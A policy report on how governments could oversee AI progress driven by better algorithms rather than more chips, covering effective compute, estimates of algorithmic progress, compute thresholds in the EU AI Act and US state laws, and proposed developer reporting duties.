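# Governing AI acceleration when software rather than hardware drives it

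## What are the hardware and software routes to faster AI, and why do governments regulate chips?

Developers of artificial intelligence improve their systems by two routes. The first is to use more computing power ("compute") by buying more chips or better ones. Engineers measure the total compute a job takes in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and they measure computing capacity in FLOP per second or simply in chips. The second route is software progress, which means finding methods that get more out of the chips developers already have. It includes better algorithms, better training data, and better ways of refining and running a finished model.

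Governments have mostly regulated the hardware route. US export rules keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, and several reporting rules apply only once the training of a model passes a set number of operations. AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI researchers and engineers, which raises the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. Progress could then speed up through more and better chips (hardware-led acceleration) or through better methods alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips (software-led acceleration). Rules about chips fit software-led acceleration much less well.

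### What developers do with compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce one model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas beforehand, and inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether for customers or for AI agents that do research inside the company.

Rules and headlines usually concern the final training run, which accounts for a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs behind its released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments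 probably made up a somewhat smaller share of the actual operations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more in total when experiments are included. An outsider who tracked only final training runs would have concluded that the company was scaling down.

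The public knows almost nothing about inference compute for research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list it among the inputs for which no data are available. Inference compute matters because a developer can switch the same chips from one task to another. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. If the copies are good enough at research, the developer could use them as research staff without buying more chips.

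### Effective compute

Researchers put the two routes on one scale with a simple product:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute, A is software efficiency relative to a base year, and E is effective compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the operations, A rises fourfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced effective compute by considering how many more operations developers would have needed to match the models of 2018 by only scaling up those of 2012.

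Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year, and that some years later three firms train its successors.

| | C (FLOP) | A | E (FLOP, base-year methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Firm that mostly buys chips | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 12 × 10²⁶ |
| Firm that mostly improves software | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 12 × 10²⁶ |
| Firm that adds no compute | 1 × 10²⁶ | 12 | 12 × 10²⁶ |

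By this formula, the three new models should be about equally capable. An inspector who counts operations would see a sixfold increase at the chip buyer, a doubling at the software firm and no change at the last. A can be large, at least for old capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain by 2026 in the efficiency of reaching the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

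The formula treats a better algorithm as worth the same at every scale, and the evidence is against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the tested innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale added up to less than a tenfold gain, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the historical gain came from methods that help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and C, multiplied by C. If C is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. In that case, a freeze on chips would eventually stop progress too.

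They also offer a less reassuring reading of the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If so, a company with many automated researchers and no new chips might look for other methods that work, and find some.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises two further objections to effective compute. Some calculations must run one after another, so extra chips cannot speed them up, and software may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. *GATE* still uses effective compute because it is a useful abstraction that the major laboratories themselves use in planning. That seems right. Effective compute is useful for reasoning about the hardware and software routes, although nobody can measure it directly.

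### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce models that can find further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

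The loops differ most in how long each cycle takes. In the table, the delays and room for growth are Forethought's estimates, while the physical traces follow from the kind of work each loop involves.

| Loop | Main delay in one turn | Physical traces | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for refinements to an existing one | Few: the same buildings and chips, doing different jobs | About 10¹²-fold |
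| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | New equipment orders, new chip models, shipments | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Construction sites, mines, power supply, machine tools | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, partly because it is short. AI companies can also watch their own engineers at work and generate the data they need to automate that work. Chipmaking is harder to automate because much of the knowledge is held by individual specialists at other companies, who pass it from master to apprentice, and because chip experiments have to happen in the physical world. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots.

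Even when each loop is quick, progress may not accelerate, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The research workforce has to grow fast enough to make up for this. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows down. In general, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles output.

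Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone clears this bar once AI has taken over the research, against 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and calls these numbers very rough. The software figure rests on an estimate that each doubling of cognitive input yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would fizzle out quickly at the low end of that range and explode at the high end, so the 50% is better read as a sign of how little is known than as a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues think the software loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

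For governments, it is more useful to know whose cooperation each route requires. Making better chips requires cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where much of the semiconductor industry is based, and building more factories requires mines, builders and power companies in many countries. Any of them could refuse, or at least notice what was happening. A developer on the software route needs only the chips and algorithms it already has, and would most likely be an American company. It could also grow without any new chip production by renting or buying existing chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

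### Why chips became the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute. It first argues that compute is important to AI development. The compute used to train notable models had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, while the operations that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more, which suggests that they saw no cheaper way to build the most capable models. The paper also argues for acting early in a model's life, because a rule that waits for deployment may come too late. Once a model exists, thieves or users can copy it and run it on a few chips in places that no regulator can search.

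Four properties, on this account, make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

- **Detectable.** Training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before networking and cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
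- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and compare their speed, memory and connections in standard units.
- **Produced by a concentrated supply chain.** TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with machines for etching the finest circuits that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

These claims need some qualification. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Concentration also varies along the supply chain. They put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips at over 90%, but that figure excludes the rival chips that Google designs. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping the equivalent of two million H100s in such chips every three months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

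Governments can use these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to report large clusters. Allocation means influencing who can build which systems, and when. Export controls do this by denying access to compute, and public research clusters do it by subsidizing access. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* suggests that a government could also buy a large reserve of compute and use it to adjust the pace of the whole field. Enforcement means ensuring that developers follow the rules, for instance with chips that cannot link into large clusters, or with a digital lock that several parties must open before a risky training run can start.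 Export controls and reporting duties were already in force when these two devices were proposed, but neither device was available.

### Software against the same four tests

Sastry and colleagues graded algorithms too. They rated them low on detectability and excludability, and medium on quantifiability and on concentration of supply.

Software advances earn their low marks because they are hard to detect and hard to keep from others. An algorithmic advance can be a few lines of code or less. Eth and Davidson count among software gains the discovery that a language model reasons better when the user tells it to "think step by step". A data centre running a better training method looks the same from outside as any other. Anyone can copy a published method for free, and one person's use of it takes nothing from another's. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in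 the 1970s and failed. Developers keep their newest methods more secret than they did in the days of GPT-2, but this lets the company rather than the state decide who can use them, and hackers or departing staff can expose them.

The medium marks are fair for a historian with a set of published models, but they seem too high for a regulator who needs a number this month. Software has no agreed unit, so researchers infer A after the fact, as the part of a capability gain that added compute does not explain. Economists infer productivity in much the same way, from the growth that labour and capital do not explain. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the estimate depends heavily on which older algorithm serves as the reference.

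A rating of "medium" for how concentrated the supply of algorithms is seems about right. No single company dominates that supply as ASML does for advanced lithography machines, and a good idea can come from a university or a rival country. But Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations at the frontier, and a method whose benefits appear only at large scale has to come from someone with a large cluster. So a government may know which few companies to ask, even if it cannot control a supplier of algorithms.

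Software progress also depends on hardware. Automated researchers and their experiments run on chips, and every new model has to be trained. Eth and Davidson treat the limited number of parallel experiments and the months it takes to train a model as the two main obstacles to software-led acceleration, though they think more efficient methods could reduce both. C therefore both multiplies A and affects how fast A can grow. C is also increasing, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Hardware-led and software-led acceleration differ in degree, and a real episode would probably mix them.

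The degree still matters a good deal for policy. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms let more actors reach any given level of capability, but reply that as long as greater scale improves results, the most capable models will come from the few with the most compute. This addresses the worry that other developers will catch up, but it helps less with a leading developer that already owns its chips and raises A tenfold internally. From a chip registry, the government would learn who that developer is but not that it had made the tenfold gain. Export controls would still hold back a rival by leaving it with fewer chips, unless it obtained the better algorithm too. A lock on the chips could still stop the work, but only if someone knew there was a reason to use it. The central question for any government that has built its AI policy on chips is how much of each use of compute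 (visibility, allocation, enforcement) survives when A rather than C grows fast.

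## Can outsiders tell whether chips or algorithms are driving AI progress?

To learn whether A is outrunning C, a government has to divide the growth of effective compute between the two. Economists call this kind of division growth accounting. Because E = C × A is a product, growth factors multiply and their logarithms add, so each route's share is its own logarithm over the total. If compute grows x-fold in a year and software efficiency grows y-fold, then

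chips' share = ln x / (ln x + ln y)

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, a little faster than the 4.1-fold that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models. If software efficiency grows threefold, the chips' share of growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. The share drops to 47% if software efficiency grows sixfold, and to 28% if it grows sixtyfold. Because of the logarithms, these shares differ much less than the growth in effective compute itself, which is fifteenfold a year in the first case and 300-fold in the last.

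In older fields of computing, hardware and algorithms contributed fairly evenly to progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites a 2013 survey by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical search problem, which found that algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and an equal amount. That would put hardware's share between a half and two-thirds. Grace thought even this overstated the contribution of algorithms, since people prefer to measure fields that are moving fast. For modern AI, outsiders can estimate x with some effort, but they have to infer y.

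### How researchers estimate the software rate

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation relating a model's performance to its size, training data and release date. They attributed to algorithms any improvement that size and data didn't explain, which came to a factor of about 22,000 over the period. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho concedes that they had assumed all developers had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that this error could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine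 times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work from test scores instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%, so they joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Every model gets a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To find the part that software contributed, they fitted a straight line:

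capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when algorithms and data stay the same, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same algorithms and data, which separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e raised to the power 0.297/0.168 gives software growth of about sixfold a year.

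The weak point in these estimates is k. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and software growth of fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Including error margins, the estimates range from no software progress to fiftyfold growth a year. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and software contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 of that, so its share could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

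A higher figure comes from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a given level of capability, finds the models that reached it with record-low training compute, and fits a trend line to that compute over time. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell roughly 16- to 60-fold each year.

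Such lines are noisy because each is fitted to only a handful of models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. The compute figures for these proprietary models are also weak guesses. However, in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, three capability levels that did not include the disputed models still gave gains of 16- to 26-fold a year, so the high result does not depend on those models alone.

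### Why the estimates differ

The gap between threefold and sixtyfold exists partly because the studies measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an old capability falls. A developer that wants to match last year's best model can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a developer at the frontier much less, because it has no better model to copy. Catch-up can therefore be very fast while the frontier advances more slowly. A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate how many groups could soon build a dangerous model, and the frontier rate to judge whether one leading company could pull away.

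The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate includes only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent gains came from post-training, especially in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Outsiders cannot convert this into a yearly rate because the companies publish so little about post-training compute. Anthropic has given a figure of threefold a year, but calls it informal and offers no reasoning for it.

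Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three figures that imply nearly the same halving time, between six and eight months. Two concern training efficiency, but the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which the paper says fell mostly because of distillation.

The choice of test matters even in a controlled experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, took one public model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, at five budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, well below the other estimates. Models trained on one newer collection, the Pile, did worse than those trained on an older one built from web pages that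 Reddit users had recommended. The Pile includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, while the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose, so the Pile might well have done better than the older collection on a coding test.

The table applies the formula to each estimate, with compute growing fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Software growth a year | Chips' share |
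|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) | 59% (80–28%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6× (1–50×) | 47% (100–29%) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, all training methods, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 37–28% |
| Patel and Han | Small controlled pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 78% |

Ho's own best guess, with post-training included, is tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The chips' share would be 70% at twofold and 29% at fiftyfold. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that both chips and algorithms have mattered, but they can't tell which has mattered more.

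### When chips and software depend on each other

Better data would narrow these ranges, but the formula would still have a deeper problem, which is that many methods improve efficiency more in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models at a range of sizes, using both the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They extrapolate that at 2023 training budgets, even an early Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

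When a new method's advantage grows with scale, the shares of progress credited to compute and to algorithms depend on which is calculated first. Suppose a developer switches to a new method and raises its compute tenfold. The new method is worth a factor of 4 at the old budget and a factor of 10 at the new one. This 2.5-fold increase is close to what the fitted curves imply for the Transformer over the LSTM when compute grows tenfold. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match the result, effective compute rises 100-fold (10 × 10).

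An analyst who adds the chips first credits them with a factor of 10, which is half the growth on a logarithmic scale, and leaves half for software. An analyst who adds the software first credits it with a factor of 4, or 30%, and leaves 70% for chips. Both calculations are correct, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Publishing three numbers would be more informative: 50% for chips alone, 30% for software alone, and 20% that appeared only because the developer changed both.

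The choice of reference model causes a similar difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a standard refinement in which only part of the model processes each word. Their efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so all the apparent progress comes from scaling up.

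This affects what a government should expect from a freeze on training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses what appear to be earlier figures from the same study. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and software 3.5-fold, growth accounting attributes 44% of total growth to software. A freeze that slowed software to 1.9-fold would leave about 22% of that total growth, rather than the 44% an official might infer.

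The 22% figure is a poor basis for policy because most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which can happen only once, and a freeze at today's budgets would start from a level far above 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought also points out that if each level of compute opens up methods that were useless at lower levels, researchers with a fixed but very large stock of chips might find more improvements than the past suggests.

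The experimental evidence is thin as well. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across more than four orders of magnitude from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They report a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, but changing the gap between the two fitted slopes by a quarter moves the estimate to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at a point inside the experiment. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a separate test on a model with 165 million parameters, in which three methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold. His team used the research literature to estimate that the Transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale-dependence, since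 they treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. In two other studies that Forethought cites, that gain was 7-fold and 20-fold, and rose with compute.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how this could mislead an observer who counts chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer working under US export controls, trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours, on more powerful chips, for its largest LLaMA 3.1 model. Under simple accounting, nearly the whole difference would count as software progress. Josephson agrees that better algorithms explain the difference, but adds that the most effective ones work best at scale, so DeepSeek still needed a large cluster to benefit from them.

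### Better data and hidden compute

Scale-dependence cannot explain all of the progress. Epoch AI's review notes that models improved in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier cause. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at benchmarks. He thinks Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

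Patel and Han estimate that over six years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but the combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold. The two gains therefore overlap, and an agency that treated them as independent would overstate the total. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on model design. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory, a benefit that does not show up in measures of efficiency at small scale. Careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor data along with the good.

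Better data counts as software progress in the sense used here, but for a regulator it differs from a better algorithm because developers buy much of it, and those purchases leave contracts and invoices. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Synthetic data is harder to classify because companies use chips to make it. A developer may run a large model for weeks to write training material for a smaller one. Outsiders who count only the smaller model's training run will see a large gain in efficiency, but part of that gain came from the computation used to run the larger model.

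The error can be large, because outsiders attribute to software whatever progress the growth in compute doesn't explain. Suppose a developer's compute for a model grows fivefold and its software efficiency threefold, but half of the new total compute goes into generating data. An outsider who misses that half sees compute grow only 2.5-fold. To explain the same model performance, the outsider would infer a sixfold gain in software efficiency, and the chips' apparent share of progress would fall from 59% to 34%. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which leaves plenty of room for such errors.

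### What a monitoring agency would need

Cunningham and colleagues list the largest unknowns that companies could resolve by reporting: how fast software efficiency grows inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference compute, and how much of the research AI systems do. An agency would also need figures for training compute, which outsiders mostly have to estimate for the closed models of 2026.

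It would also need experiments at a realistic scale. The re-runs by Patel and Han stop at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A developer could close most of that gap by training four combinations, each pairing the old or current model recipe with the old or current data, at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The twelve runs would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 5% of one run at 10²⁶, although tuning would add to that total.

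A practical reporting duty could consist of five items.

| What the developer reports | How often | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used for each major model, including unreleased ones: pretraining, post-training and data generation separately, with the name of any model whose outputs it learned from | Per model | Where to set a compute threshold, and when to revise it |
| Share of chip time spent on experiments, training, internal inference and customers | Quarterly | Whether to limit chips in general or one use of them |
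| Results of old and current recipes, re-run at three or more scales | Twice a year | How far a freeze on chips would slow this developer |
| Least compute with which the developer can now match a fixed older model, with and without distillation | Twice a year | How soon smaller groups could reach the same capability, and when safeguards must be ready |
| Spending on purchased data and training environments | Yearly | Whether oversight should extend to data suppliers |

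The share of research that AI systems perform would mainly be a warning sign of acceleration. Much of the rest could stay confidential, and the agency would get a few ratios from the re-runs without learning the methods behind them.

Officials could use those ratios to estimate how much software progress a limit on the size of training runs would remove. If the current recipe beats the old one by a factor of 4 at all three scales, its advantage does not depend on large runs, and a limit would leave the gain intact. If the factors are 4, 10 and 25 as runs get larger, much of the developer's software progress depends on large runs, and a limit would remove part of it. The ratios would cover only methods already in use, so officials could not infer from them what automated researchers might discover next on the same chips.

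The agency, rather than the developer, would have to choose the old recipe, the tests and how much effort to spend on tuning. Old methods perform badly unless they are tuned carefully. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM with the settings recommended in 2017 did clearly worse on modern data than one with a single setting changed, and they could hardly scale up a Transformer with an older training procedure beyond a certain batch size. A developer that neglected the old recipe, by accident or on purpose, would make its software progress look larger than it was. A developer that wanted to hide a breakthrough could submit last year's recipe as its current one, so the agency would need access to the code behind the model the company actually uses.

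## What happens to compute thresholds when algorithms improve?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Developers can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it, which makes it convenient to use in a statute. But better software reduces the compute needed for any given capability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. How fast they improve depends on the rate of this reduction, which is called catch-up progress.

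### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold to pose "systemic risk", though the provider may try to prove otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users.

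Three US states have adopted a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations: California in SB 53, New York in the RAISE Act and Illinois in SB 315. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the definitions in the three laws "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The definitions also include a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and California and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers above both thresholds.

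The table follows the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The comparison with New York comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Line | What counts towards it | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
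| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | A public report with each release; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million: a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: yearly independent audits from 2028 |
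| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, in substance | Duties that differ in detail, with no independent audit |

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on the counting rules. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ to generate training data, and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ under the EU's method. California's definition does not mention data generation, and without it the total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining when they wrote. That argument is weaker for reasoning models, which get much of their ability from post-training.

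None of these rules requires a developer to count the compute used by failed experiments or by AI agents that do research. A company could use most of its chips for such work and remain below the threshold as long as no single model passed it. Officials also have to trust the totals they receive. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both the EU Act and the revoked US executive order relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

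### How long a line lasts

Let T be the compute that a dangerous capability needs today, T′ the threshold, and g the factor by which better software cuts the requirement each year. After t years the capability needs T/gᵗ. It slips under the threshold when T/gᵗ = T′, and solving for t gives the erosion time:

t = ln(T/T′) / ln(g)

A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today is a factor of ten above a threshold of 10²⁵, and the natural logarithm of that factor is 2.30. If g is 3, the compute it needs falls below the threshold after about 2.1 years. This takes 1.3 years at g = 6 and about 7 months at g = 60, the top of the range for catch-up progress. For a given g, the time depends only on the ratio of T to T′, so a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP would fall below the American thresholds of 10²⁶ just as quickly.

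The formula assumes that g stays constant, but g changes under software-led acceleration. If g were 3 in the first year and then jumped to 60, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the threshold less than four months after the jump, instead of thirteen. Officials who had calculated the erosion time from past data would find out too late that the threshold no longer covered the capability.

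Legislatures act more slowly than algorithms improve. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In Illinois, the first official report that might recommend updates is due in January 2029. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold itself through secondary legislation. Even if thresholds were reviewed every year and updated immediately, the compute needed for a given capability could fall threefold to sixtyfold between reviews.

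### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that nobody needs to worry about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Many of them will probably be well behind the frontier by then, but their developers will still have to file reports and officials will have to read them.

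Excess coverage comes mainly from cheaper chips and larger budgets, which bring more developers over the threshold without making a model trained at the threshold any more dangerous. That is a reason to raise the threshold. Better software makes a model trained just below the threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. The EU AI Act lists both algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for changing its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters confused the two effects.

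Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and 10²⁵ about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions about the price of renting chips. At g = 3, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ after 2.1 years, and on past trends each operation would cost half as much by then. Together, the two routes would cut the cost of the final training run from about $70 million to about $3.5 million, which many more groups could afford.

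Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. This would spare many developers but immediately exempt every model between the old and new thresholds. At g = 3, that would reduce coverage as much as 2.1 years of erosion.

### Gains that training compute does not record

A model can become more capable without further training if it computes for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that enough of this extra inference could make a model trained below a compute threshold as powerful as one trained above it. But extra inference eventually stops helping unless researchers find better ways to use it. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference, for example, might waste most of it.

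Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists other gains of this kind, such as tools, search and room for much longer inputs. She cites an estimate that the methods studied so far were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If h stands for this multiple, the erosion time becomes

t = ln(T / (h × T′)) / ln(g)

With h = 5 and g = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training without these methods would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight months, rather than 2.1 years. With h = 20, it would already be below the threshold. Many estimates of g include part of the gain measured by h, so an analyst could count it twice.

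If the threshold counted inference compute as well as training compute, the total would depend on how each customer used the model, so the developer could not know it before release. A second, lower training threshold for systems that use a lot of inference might work better, but officials would still need to know how people run those systems.

Developers can also reuse existing models through distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the example of a smaller "student" model that is nearly as capable as its "teacher" but takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU Act lets the Commission address this by also classifying models by benchmarks and other indicators.

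California's law has a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a student with 2 × 10²⁵. The company is a frontier developer, but the student is not a frontier model. The company could probably release the student without the report required for frontier models, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving such smaller models. If a firm with no large models of its own trained the student on answers bought from the teacher's owner, that firm would have no duties under the law. A developer that fine-tunes a large model is still covered, because the original training run counts toward the threshold.

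### The dispute over thresholds as a filter

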